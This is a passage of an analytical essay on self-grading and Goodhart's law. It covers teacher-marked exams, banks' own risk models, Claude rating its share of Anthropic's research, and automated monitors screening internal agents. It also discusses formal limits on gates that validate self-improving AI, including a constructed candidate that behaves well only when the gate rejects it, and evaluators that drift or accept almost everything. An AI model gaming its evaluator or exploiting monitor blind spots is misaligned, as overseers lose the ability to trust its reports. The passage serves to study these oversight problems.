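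The method only detects marking that raises scores just enough to reach the cutoff. If a school gave every pupil three extra points, the score distribution would stay smooth, so the 44% doesn't include any general leniency.

### Moving the marking out of the school

In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the scores, using data its reporters had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. In May, the state banned schools from marking any paper a second time because of its score. It then decided that teachers should stop marking their own pupils' exams from 2013. The city tried this early in some schools, sending their papers to central sites where teachers from other schools marked them. The table shows the share of borderline papers that markers pushed over the 65 line.

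| June exams | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010: own school marks, with second marking near the line | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011: own school marks, second marking banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012: outside marking in the trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013: outside marking everywhere | None apparent | None apparent |

The ban on second marking removed about four fifths of the inflation. Outside marking removed the rest, and the 0.4% in 2012 is too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison for that year is unusually good evidence, because officials had no formula for picking the trial schools and those schools' earlier exam results were much like the others'. It doesn't show whether outside marking would have been enough without the ban, since no school had outside marking while second marking was still allowed. The new markers were also New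 York teachers, so the improvement didn't depend on finding a different kind of marker.

### Who gained from the extra points

The rewards and penalties tied to exam results do not explain the inflation. The federal government and then the city had begun to judge schools partly by their results, and a randomised experiment offered some schools bonuses that depended partly on pass rates. But markers pushed up 60% of borderline papers in 2001 and 2002, before these schemes began, and 42% between 2008 and 2010, when they were all running. Schools that got a D or F from the city inflated scores about as often as schools that got an A or B (43% and 42%). Schools offered bonuses inflated scores slightly less often than the comparison schools (41% and 44%).

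The habit followed particular groups of teachers. A high rate in one period predicted a high rate in the next where the same teachers stayed in a subject, but hardly did where all of them had left. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mainly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing, and that doing so had become a "cultural norm". They reach this conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations, and they had no data on who marked which paper. If they are right, this was explicit gaming, because the markers knew where the line was and deliberately moved papers over it, though not for their own benefit.

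Some of the inflated marks may have been more accurate than the marks the papers earned. A teacher may know that a good pupil had a bad day, which the exam paper doesn't show. Markers do seem to have used such knowledge, since pupils with poor behaviour records were less likely to have their marks raised. But if markers only correct upwards, the pass rate becomes less informative, even when each correction is well meant.

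An inflated mark raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered their chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10. After the reforms, most pupils who narrowly failed retook the exam, and some went on to score well above 65. If their marks had been inflated, they would have had no reason to go back and learn the material, which is the damage to the activity itself that Campbell warned about.

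### Banks that graded their own loans

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could calculate how much capital they needed in two ways. The standard rules required €8 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending to nearly any company, however risky. Under the model-based rules, the bank estimated each company's chance of defaulting within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement, which was lower when the estimate was lower.

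Supervisors had to approve each model, the bank had to have used it internally for at least three years, and the bank had to validate it every year. Approval took time, so a bank often had some loans under each set of rules. It estimated the default risk for all of these loans, but only the estimates for loans under the model-based rules affected how much capital it had to hold.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that had opted for the model-based rules. During the changeover, a bank's estimate of how likely a company was to default within a year affected capital only if the loan already counted under the new rules, and some loans were still awaiting approval. When the same company had one loan of each kind at different banks, the estimate for the same year was 22–29% lower at the bank where it affected capital.

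The low estimates were also wrong. In every year from 2008 to 2012, more of the borrowers under the model-based rules defaulted than the banks had predicted. The recession probably doesn't explain this, because the same banks' default predictions for loans still under the standard rules were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. Supervisors hadn't approved the worst models first, either. The approved models were somewhat better than the others at telling risky companies from safe ones, even though they underestimated the risk overall.

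The next table sorts the loans under the model-based rules into four equal groups by the bank's own estimate. The last two columns give the capital required per €100 of unsecured lending, first using the banks' estimates and then the actual default rates.

| Bank's estimate of default risk | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital from estimates | Capital from actual defaults |
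|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The capital formula is steepest for the safest companies, so slightly lowering an estimated default rate saves the most capital when the estimate is already low, which is also where the estimates were least accurate. Behn and colleagues roughly calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

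The first row probably exaggerates the effect of incentives, because sorting loans by their estimates puts honest underestimates in the lowest group, another case of regressional Goodhart. But honest mistakes should also have put overestimates in the highest group, and the banks' estimates were too low there as well. Banks with less spare capital also gave lower estimates than other banks for the same company in the same year, which random error wouldn't produce.

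The banks may have known that loans under the model-based rules were riskier than they told their supervisors. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on those loans and 7.9% on the rest, and the difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on defaults, because Behn and colleagues had to reconstruct the interest rates from other records and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

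Behn and colleagues found that the bias came with new lending, and that estimates did not drop significantly when an existing borrower moved to the new rules. In 2010, estimates were too low by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Banks may have given less weight to bad news that doesn't appear in a company's accounts, such as doubts about its managers. Behn and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law and say that their paper isn't about outright fraud. The bias could come from explicit gaming, implicit gaming or both.

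This case is more discouraging than the exams because supervisors were already checking the banks. They inspected the method but left the banks to produce the numbers, and the score gap lasted through all five years of the data, even though the central bank's own register recorded the defaults. In New York, score inflation disappeared once outsiders marked the exams. The German banks also gained from their flattering estimates, since those that adopted the new rules increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't.

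### Claude rates Claude's share of the work

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build the next Claude, and in September 2026 it published an index of how much of that work Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. This is level AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

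Claude also did the rating, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model then assigned each one a level.

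The practical reasons for this approach are that investigating 15,000 tasks is slow and human attention was already scarce at the company. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. Any developer faces the same pressure to let models check models.

The headline figure, the share of tasks at AL4, is sensitive to small errors by the judge because most tasks sit one level below, at AL3. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and the judge has to decide whether the direction was close or merely supervisory. Suppose the recorded shares are 26% at AL4 and 64% at AL3, and the judge wrongly promoted one in ten of the tasks that belonged at AL3. The true share at AL4 would then be about 19%, which would still leave most of the rise since February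 intact. However, six levels are too few to check for leniency by looking for a dip in the distribution, as Dee and colleagues did.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic would want the number to be too high or too low. A high figure might impress investors but alarm governments. Conitzer thinks some scepticism is natural when AI companies may soon sell shares at very high valuations, though he wonders whether any company would advertise its product by stressing how much damage it could do. The absence of a motive would be little reassurance, because the New York teachers inflated marks whether or not their schools stood to gain.

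For now, nobody has to meet a target on the index, either. The German models were in the same position when banks used them only internally. IT之家 notes that the figures would be expected to change if developers coordinated to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. If such an agreement limited the share of research that AI may lead, the border between AL3 and AL4 would matter as much as the border between 64 and 65.

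Anthropic made at least one choice that lowered its own safety figures. It reported that safety work took 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one July week, and 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out itself. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* explains that if work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

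### Who checks thirty thousand agents?

About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. As a safeguard, the company screens every action before it happens. Of more than a billion screening decisions that month, about one in 47,000 was a block. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

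A low rate of blocked actions is reassuring only if the monitor is strict, because a lenient monitor would block few actions anyway. A high pass rate on tests.py has the same weakness. A person could notice that the monitor was missing something only by reading the 50 transcripts, but the automated review selects those transcripts, so they provide little evidence of what the review overlooked.

Even human review may not add much. Conitzer compares the reviewer to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk, and asks whether the judge would ever go against the label. He expects people to find it harder still to push back when a very capable AI argues that an even more capable one is safe.

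Some people in and around the AI companies propose automating *alignment research*, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Conitzer calls full automation of this work close to a contradiction in terms. If an AI does all the later alignment research, building that AI is the last alignment research people do, and any mistake in it stays. In the report's terms, nobody outside the loop would be left to estimate true performance. He accepts that some help from capable AI is a good idea, and that an automated process would be better than nothing if companies went ahead anyway. His argument against full automation doesn't count against using models for parts of the work that people can still check.

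*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the outside evaluator METR, examines what Anthropic concluded about AI doing AI research in its own February 2026 risk report. METR objected to the use of survey answers because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked an intermediate case, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research before automating all of it. The index Anthropic published in September, with 26% of the work at AL4 and none at AL5, falls in that intermediate range, although a share of tasks doesn't measure a speed-up.

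The review seems to have been substantive. METR wrote one version about the report as it stood on 27 April and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. But the risk report and the review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had by then. By contrast, a bank's model didn't take effect until the German supervisors had finished reviewing it.

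### Where a model differs from a teacher

Teachers and bankers have names, careers and professional duties outside the test, and a journalist or a supervisor can embarrass them. A Claude judge has no reputation of its own to lose, so such pressure can only affect it through Anthropic and the people who build and instruct it.

Human markers also differ from one another. At the school a tenth of the way up the ranking, markers inflated 24% of borderline papers, compared with 56% at the school a tenth of the way from the top. Groups of teachers within one school differed too, and when they left, their habits mostly left with them. Copies of one model don't vary in this way. If Claude tends to mistake close direction for light supervision, it may do so in all 542 categories, and a second copy is unlikely to reveal the error. New York could solve its problem by using teachers from another school,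 because the inflation came from markers' ties to their pupils and the outside teachers could read essays well. But a model that judges its own family's work may misread it. Models from other developers are only a partial substitute, since they can share its errors.

The banks' estimates could also eventually be checked against what happened, because a company either defaults within the year or it doesn't. An automation index lacks this advantage, since no later event will reveal whether Claude really led a particular task in August.

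In some ways the model is easier to check than a human marker. An experimenter can hide whose work it is judging, run it again on the same task with one detail changed, or mix in tasks whose correct level people have already agreed on. Nobody could have asked a New York teacher to mark the same essay a thousand times with a different name at the top each time. These tests would expose favouritism and inconsistency fairly easily, but not mistakes the model shares with the people who agreed on the correct levels.

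### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic plans to address the problem of marking its own work by embedding evaluators from several organisations. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that the company has repeated this plan, which would give the evaluators access to its processes, systems and data comparable to what employees get. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also said that AI companies should rely on independent evaluators, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that the companies would pace the technology safely on their own.

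In mid-September, Anthropic had published its index with Claude's ratings, but its evaluators were still only planned. That week, OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI and disclosed six cases, Reuters reported. This gives outsiders new information, but OpenAI still decides which cases to include.

Employee-level access would give evaluators more than most outside reviewers get, including the Slack messages behind a rating. How much it helps will depend on how they use it. If they inspect Anthropic's method but leave Claude to produce the numbers, they will be in a similar position to the German supervisors. If they rate a random sample of the tasks themselves, without seeing Claude's answers, they will be more like the teachers at New York's central marking sites.

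They would also need to be free to publish what they find. New York State had held the Regents exam scores all along, and in 2011 an official acknowledged that the odd pattern around the pass marks had been known for some time. Three months after newspapers reported the pattern, the state ordered schools to stop the second marking.

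## Can a system validate its own improvement without outside evidence?

Outside markers ended the inflation of New York's exam scores, but a self-improving system's own evidence may sometimes be good enough to tell helpful changes from harmful ones without an outside marker. How good that evidence has to be is partly a mathematical question.

### When good and bad changes look alike

Guo and colleagues derive a limit for any acceptance rule that uses only what the agent can see, such as its test results and logs. Let $P_+$ be the probability distribution of this evidence when a candidate is at least as good as the incumbent, and $P_-$ the distribution when it is worse. The *total variation distance* between them, $\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if good and bad candidates produce the same distribution of evidence,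 and 1 if they can always be told apart from the evidence.

Suppose the rule accepts a candidate whenever the evidence falls in some set $A$. It wrongly rejects a good candidate with probability $\alpha = 1-P_+(A)$ and wrongly accepts a bad one with probability $\beta = P_-(A)$. Adding the two gives

$$\alpha+\beta = 1-\big[P_+(A)-P_-(A)\big]\;\ge\; 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)$$

because the bracket is the difference between two probabilities of one event, so it can't exceed the distance. A rule that flips coins is an average of rules like this and has the same limit.

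If the distance is 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9, so at least one of them is 0.45 or more. Suppose the only evidence is whether the agent's tests pass, and that they pass for 95% of good candidates and 85% of bad ones. A gate that accepts every pass rejects only 5% of the good candidates but accepts 85% of the bad ones. If half of all candidates are bad, 47% of the accepted candidates are bad.

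Thinking harder can't get the agent past the limit, because its conclusions add nothing to the evidence they come from. More thought can only bring a careless rule closer to the best one. More evidence can help, provided the errors are independent. Suppose each test passes 55% of good candidates and 45% of bad ones, which again gives a distance of 0.1. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of 101 such tests is wrong only about 16% of the time. But if all 101 depend on the controls always working, the other hundred may repeat the first one's mistake, and the distance stays near 0.1.

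The limit depends on what the agent can see, not on who wrote it. If the agent could see its real game score, the distance might be close to 1. Guo and colleagues call their result conditional. It doesn't show that inside evidence is always uninformative, or that their sealed audit is the only or smallest remedy. An extra signal helps only if it separates good candidates from bad ones in real use, so hidden Breakout episodes with reliable controls would still miss the agent's mistake.

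### A candidate whose behaviour depends on the verdict

A gate can fail even when it has the candidate's complete code. Moser and colleagues prove this by treating each version of an agent as a program. In their simplest case, a program's true score is 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate $V(p,q)$ takes the incumbent $p$ and the candidate $q$ and must always output either 1 to accept or 0 to reject. It is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. No program can be both sound and complete for every pair.

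To see why, take an incumbent that scores 0 and a candidate that runs the gate on itself and then outputs the opposite of the verdict:

$$q(0)=1-V(p,q)$$

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program like $q$, which runs the gate on its own code, can exist. In Breakout, $q$ would be a policy.py that runs the gate on itself and plays well only if the gate rejects it.

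Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide a non-trivial question about the behaviour of all other programs. They extend it to the seemingly easier task of picking an improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. This is also impossible in general, because one proposal's behaviour can depend on whether the gate picks it, while the rest are copies of the incumbent. Even a gate that uses randomness can't be right two thirds of the time on every pair. Hiding the gate's code keeps an attacker from building such a candidate, but the candidate still exists, and an agent may learn to predict a hidden gate's decisions from its past verdicts.

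The theorem applies to SEAL's hidden audit as much as to tests.py, since both are programs that must return a verdict, so none of this favors outside evidence in particular. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a computable procedure in the sense the proof requires. But it also doesn't show whether people would judge such candidates correctly.

The proof assumes that candidates may run forever and that the gate must handle every possible candidate, but a designer can remove both assumptions. If the gate instead runs a limited number of candidates for at most $T$ steps each and counts only what they do in that time, it can find an improvement whenever there is one. A candidate that ran this gate inside itself would time out, because the gate takes longer than $T$ steps. The same guarantee holds for games with finitely many moves and observations,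 a fixed length, known probabilities and a cap on computing time per move. Breakout could meet those conditions, though checking every possible playthrough would take impractically long. The guarantee covers only the time-limited score, which can rise while the true score falls, as in the series of updates that Moser and colleagues constructed.

Another option is to accept only changes that come with a proof of improvement, as a Gödel machine does. This rule is sound but rejects infinitely many real improvements, because no fixed proof system can prove them all. The proof can be trusted even if the agent writes it, provided the agent can't alter the proof checker or the statement that needs proving.

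*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe and gates that accept only changes they can verify as safe. When safe and unsafe changes overlap, a classifying gate can keep its total risk finite over an endless series of changes only by accepting fewer and fewer good ones, at least if the risk shrinks at the rate the theorem assumes. A verifying gate avoids this. In the companion experiments, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), all 18 classifiers failed, including one with perfect accuracy on its training data. The verifying gate worked, but its guarantee covered only a chosen domain and, for large language models, also depended on an estimate of how sharply the model's behaviour can change.

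### A judge that drifts as the system changes

A judge that is accurate about today's system may be wrong about later versions. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, models this with an alignment coefficient $\rho$, which is near 1 when the judge pushes the system towards better true performance and 0 when its guidance is useless. True performance rises on average if

$$\rho > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2+\frac{1}{S_G}+\frac{1}{S_V}\right)$$

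where $\eta$ is the size of each update and $L$ limits how sharply the slope of true performance can change. $S_G$ and $S_V$ are the signal-to-noise ratios of the system's attempts and of the judge's scores. Chojecki then assumes that $\rho$ falls in proportion to how far the updates have moved the system, because the system increasingly exploits the judge's mistakes. When $\rho$ is small, its square hardly matters, and the threshold is roughly

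$$\rho_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\frac{1}{S_G}+\frac{1}{S_V}\right)$$

As an invented example, let $\eta L$ be 0.1 and both ratios 0.25, which puts the threshold at 0.4. If $\rho$ starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 with each unit of movement, the guarantee lasts for 30 units. A judge with no noise would lower the threshold to 0.2, but $\rho$ would keep falling and the guarantee would last for only 40 units. Chojecki proposes refreshing the judge periodically, for instance with new human data or a stronger teacher.

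The decay is an assumption, which Chojecki calls heuristic. The inequality is only a sufficient condition, so performance may keep rising after $\rho$ drops below the threshold. More seriously, the derivation ignores systematic bias, which is where a misconception shared by the system and its judge would appear. Chojecki uses the same inequality to explain why a model that simply judges its own answers rarely keeps improving, and attributes this to noise shared by its answering and judging roles. But Zhou's self-judging model accepted most of its wrong answers before training began, which looks more like bias than noise.

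### Verify by Doing

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the best case for doing without outside grades. Its system has an *actor* that carries out a task and an *evaluator* that checks the result. Both use the same language model with fixed weights, but each has its own editable instructions, skills and checklists.

The evaluator opens the files and looks up the state of the applications involved, as well as reading the actor's account of what it did. In one task, the actor had to produce a budget workbook. The initial checks only confirmed that the expected labels and headers were there. An updated evaluator read the expense and revenue cells so that it could recompute the totals.

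Each task gets three rounds of two attempts, and everything resets before the next task. From the second round on, the system can test changes to the actor, the evaluator or both. A fixed reviewer compares the old and new evaluators' reports on the same attempts. The system adopts the new evaluator only if the reviewer prefers the new report regardless of which report it reads first. The system adopts a changed actor only if that actor's new attempt wins its comparisons.

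Lin and colleagues tested this on 600 office workflows from AutomationBench, 97 customer-service tasks from τ³ Banking, and 133 professional tasks from GDPval, such as preparing spreadsheets and reports. The figures are pass rates for the first two and average rubric scores for GDPval.

| Method | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six, chosen by the initial evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
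| Best competing method without outside grades | 33.7% | 45.4% | 80.1% |
| Verify by Doing, without new inspections | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Verify by Doing, with a fixed evaluator | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

On AutomationBench, more than half of the gain over a single attempt came from trying six times and letting the initial evaluator choose. Allowing the evaluator to change added between 1.3 and 2.4 points. Each figure comes from three runs, so any one of those differences could be luck, but all three were positive. There is better evidence that the evaluator improved from a separate comparison, in which Lin and colleagues gave the initial and final evaluators the same six outputs for each AutomationBench task. The final evaluator chose a passing output 35.8% of the time,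 and the initial one 31.2%. During the runs, the system also rejected 89.3% of the actor changes that had made the output worse.

The system did improve without outside grades, which counts against any claim that such improvement is impossible. But Lin and colleagues, not the system, measured the improvement. They used official checks and rubrics after the runs, and GPT-5.6-sol applied the rubrics to the GDPval work. AutomationBench pass rates rose from 30.0% after the first round to 37.0% after the third. Without the official checks, the only evidence of improvement would have been that the system's evaluator preferred the outputs it had kept.

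It also made familiar errors of judgment, such as mistaking a file's timestamp for a business date in one finance task and choosing an output that failed. Lin and colleagues warn that the actor, the evaluator and the reviewer may misread evidence in the same way, and they haven't tested more than three rounds. The benchmark-guided search still did better on all three sets of tasks. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar result for training, in which loops that supply their own supervision improve on the original model but level off below what correct labels achieve.

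### Is contact with the environment outside evidence?

Lin and colleagues use "external feedback" to mean benchmark scores or reference labels, and by that definition their evaluator has none. But some of what the evaluator sees comes close to an outside check, if that means evidence about true performance that the system didn't write and can't alter. For example, when the evaluator looks up whether a customer's record has changed, the application provides the answer. The actor can change the record by doing the task, but it can't make the application report a change that never happened unless it can tamper with the application.

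The evaluator still decides which records to look up and what they mean, so its verdict is inside evidence even when it rests on outside facts. In one sales task, it accepted the actor's untested claim that a service was unavailable, although it could have looked up the facts. Outside facts do seem to matter, because scores fell by 1.9 to 3.5 points when Lin and colleagues made the evaluator judge from existing records without new inspections.

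How much an actor can learn from its environment also depends on the task. After making a transfer, it can check with the banking system that the money arrived. If it writes a workbook, it can check that the totals add up, but the workbook is its own product and doesn't show whether the client will find it useful. Evidence gathered under the wrong conditions is limited too. A Breakout agent could play a thousand games with reliable controls and learn nothing about playing with unreliable ones.

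*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws a similar boundary. It calls a loop *epistemically closed* to the extent that the training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from one family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. A program that learns a game by playing against itself isn't closed, even if it never sees a human game, because the rules determine who wins. By that standard, Verify by Doing is only partly closed, because its evaluator comes from the same model as its actor but the task request and the applications don't.

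### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that an AI system improving itself in isolation inside a data centre would mostly get better at its own tests. Its scores would rise as if it were approaching superintelligence, but the gains wouldn't carry over to the world outside. Some people expect instead that AI that can do AI research will rapidly improve itself until it surpasses people at everything, perhaps without leaving the data centre.

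Reed begins by claiming that models get good at what they practise. They can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses, which suggests to him that they learn skills separately rather than acquiring one general ability. Practice requires data, and for most work the available text describes the task without recording anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example wouldn't help where there are no examples. Coding is his main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

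He also doesn't think the system could simulate the data it lacks. Without access to the real task, it couldn't tell whether its simulation was any good. Some of that data, such as what millions of customers will choose, doesn't exist yet. He thinks a better algorithm for learning on the job wouldn't solve this either, because the system would need varied real problems to find out which algorithm was better.

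Reed's one measurement of the gap between scores and ability is that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automated graders accept. This shows that the score is too high, but not that real ability stays the same as the score rises, because the maintainers would still accept slightly more than half. Much of the rest of his argument is judgment, as he admits when he calls his claim about missing data partly a guess.

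### Where the check is exact

Formal proof is a good test of Reed's argument because a program can check every step. Moser and colleagues used one such program, Lean, to check their three main theorems. A system that wrote its own proofs and submitted them to Lean could improve in complete isolation, and a rise in the number of hard theorems it proved would be a real gain in ability. AlphaGo Zero has already become superhuman at Go by playing against itself, which Chojecki attributes to the rules of the game, because they serve as a judge without noise.

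These cases show that isolated self-improvement doesn't always produce meaningless scores. They don't contradict Reed's conclusion, which is about tasks such as running a company or curing Alzheimer's disease, where no such judge exists.

An exact check can also verify the wrong property. Suppose a system must prove that its sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. It could validly prove this of a program that always returns an empty list, because the specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Lean could confirm that Moser and colleagues' theorems follow from their definitions, but not that those definitions capture what anyone means by a better agent. Tests provide weaker evidence than proofs because they cover only the cases somebody thought of, which is how a lookup table could pass 97% of the visible tests for a C compiler.

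The main disagreement, then, is over whether practice at proofs and programming also makes a system better at fields like medicine or management. If it does, an isolated system could gain real ability in those fields, though it would have no good way to confirm this from inside. Reed sees little sign of such transfer. Verify by Doing doesn't settle the question, because it improved professional work only within single tasks and kept nothing from one task to the next.

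Reed also leaves open how much contact with the world would be enough. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that developers mix outside signals into their loops, though nobody has worked out the minimum rate needed to sustain improvement. A rate may be the wrong measure, because in Go the share of human games in the training data can fall to zero while the rules still decide every result correctly.

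## How can an outside check stay informative while the system improves?

The rules of Go can determine the winner between players of any strength, but most outside tests eventually stop being useful. A set of a hundred programming tasks can rank agents that solve between 20 and 80 of them. Once every agent solves all hundred, the test can't show which one is best. Harder tasks would separate the agents again, but the new scores would be difficult to compare with the old ones. If the system picks the new tasks, a rising score may again mean only that the test got easier.

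In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent show why a test that everyone passes gives training nothing to work with. Suppose a model gives answer $y_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ and an evaluator scores it $E(y_i)$, so that the average score is $\sum_i \alpha_i E(y_i)$. Moving a little probability from $y_j$ to $y_i$ changes that average at the rate

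$$E(y_i)-E(y_j)$$

If both answers get full marks, the rate is zero.

An evaluator can stay informative by writing new criteria for each batch of answers. Researchers trained one to do this, and part of its reward for a yes-or-no criterion was $\bar v(1-\bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the share of answers that meet the criterion. This part is highest, at 0.25, when the criterion splits the batch in half. In a batch of eight, "uses more than 200 words" could earn 0.25, while a criterion that separates the only wrong answer from the other seven earns 0.11. Swapping every yes and no leaves this part of the reward unchanged, so it can't show which answers are better. The researchers therefore applied the criteria to answers whose ranking they already knew, and also rewarded criteria that reproduced the ranking. Examples like these, whose correct verdicts stay fixed while the evaluator changes, form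 an *anchor*.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its judge

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a self-improving system around an anchor. The name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species keep adapting because their competitors do. Each version of the system is a body of code that contains agents for the tasks, evaluators that grade their work, and a *meta-agent* that rewrites the code. The search works like this:

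1. The system freezes its current evaluators, such as a reviewer of scientific papers. Only these grade the agents' work until the next checkpoint.
2. It repeatedly either has a version write an edited copy of itself or runs an existing version on one more task.
3. Some edits produce new evaluators. The system tests these on the anchor, which for reviewers is a set of papers with known decisions to accept or reject.
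4. At the checkpoint, the evaluator with the best cautious score on the anchor takes over. The incumbent wins ties.
5. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. Scores from other sources, such as program tests, remain.
6. The search resumes until the next checkpoint, which comes after about twice as many evaluations as the last.

The cautious score in step 4 is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution. For an evaluator with $S$ correct and $F$ incorrect verdicts, it is

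$$\text{Quantile}_{0.05}\big[\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)\big]$$

Suppose the incumbent has judged 80 of 100 examples correctly and a challenger 9 of 10. The challenger has the higher observed accuracy, but the incumbent stays because its cautious score is about 0.73 and the challenger's is about 0.64. Iacob and colleagues prove that if every cautious score is within $\eta$ of the evaluator's exact accuracy on the anchor, a replacement can be at most $2\eta$ less accurate than the evaluator it replaces.

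Erasing the old scores in step 5 keeps the search from ranking agents by a mixture of old and new standards. When Iacob and colleagues left the old scores in place, a replacement hardly changed the ranking. But replacing erased scores costs money, so the checkpoints become rarer. With doubling intervals, a run of 12,288 evaluations re-scores at most about 25,000 old results, while re-scoring everything after each evaluation could take about 75 million re-scorings.

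Another experiment kept the same reviewer throughout. Although only half of the human papers in the data had been accepted, by the end this reviewer accepted all 75 papers that the writing agent produced for validation, so its decisions could no longer be used to tell one writer from another.

The meta-agent may edit almost anything, including its own instructions, but not the scoring program or the anchor, and it never sees the results that determine which version is kept. In a blog post about an earlier version of the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that fixed answers keep the evaluator from drifting but also limit it to what those answers can measure.

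### Two more tasks out of 28

The coding results have an outside check because a program tests the code. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the system's best coder solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks at low reasoning effort. A similar search without a changing reviewer produced a coder that solved 75.0%. With only 28 held-out tasks, that is a difference of two tasks (23 against 21), and each kind of search was run only once. On Polyglot, the programming benchmark that Zhang and colleagues also used, the system solved about 119 of 166 held-out tasks and the comparison search about 116, though the system used fewer tokens.

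It isn't clear that the changing reviewer caused the DeepSWE gain. The system replaced its reviewer eleven times, but the winning coder appeared after only three replacements. Iacob and colleagues report that every reviewer before the last accepted nearly all the patches it saw, including more than 80% of those that failed the benchmark's tests. Their verdicts therefore gave the search almost no information. The final reviewer rejected about four fifths of the failing patches but also about two thirds of the good ones. The search may have been lucky, but it may also have gained from building a reviewer, because most of its code changes affected parts that the coder and reviewer shared.

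A moving test had a clearer benefit in a robotics experiment, where agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. In five searches, the robot always practised walking on open ground, while in five others it met gradually larger obstacles. Iacob and colleagues then tested every search on a different task, jumping. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five without. The researchers had written the schedule of obstacles in advance, so the agents could not influence how the test changed.

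### What acceptance by model reviewers shows

Nobody has a program that can determine whether a scientific paper is good. Iacob and colleagues had each writing agent produce a hundred papers and gave them to four model reviewers. The table shows the percentage of papers each reviewer accepted.

| Reviewer | Writer from the fixed-evaluator search | Red Queen writer at similar cost | Best Red Queen writer |
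|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's reviewer | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Published HyperAgents reviewer | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| The Red Queen system's own reviewer | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The gain doesn't depend on the system grading its own work, since the average still rises from 25.7% to 43.7% without its own reviewer. The writer also learned something that worked on reviewers it didn't train against.

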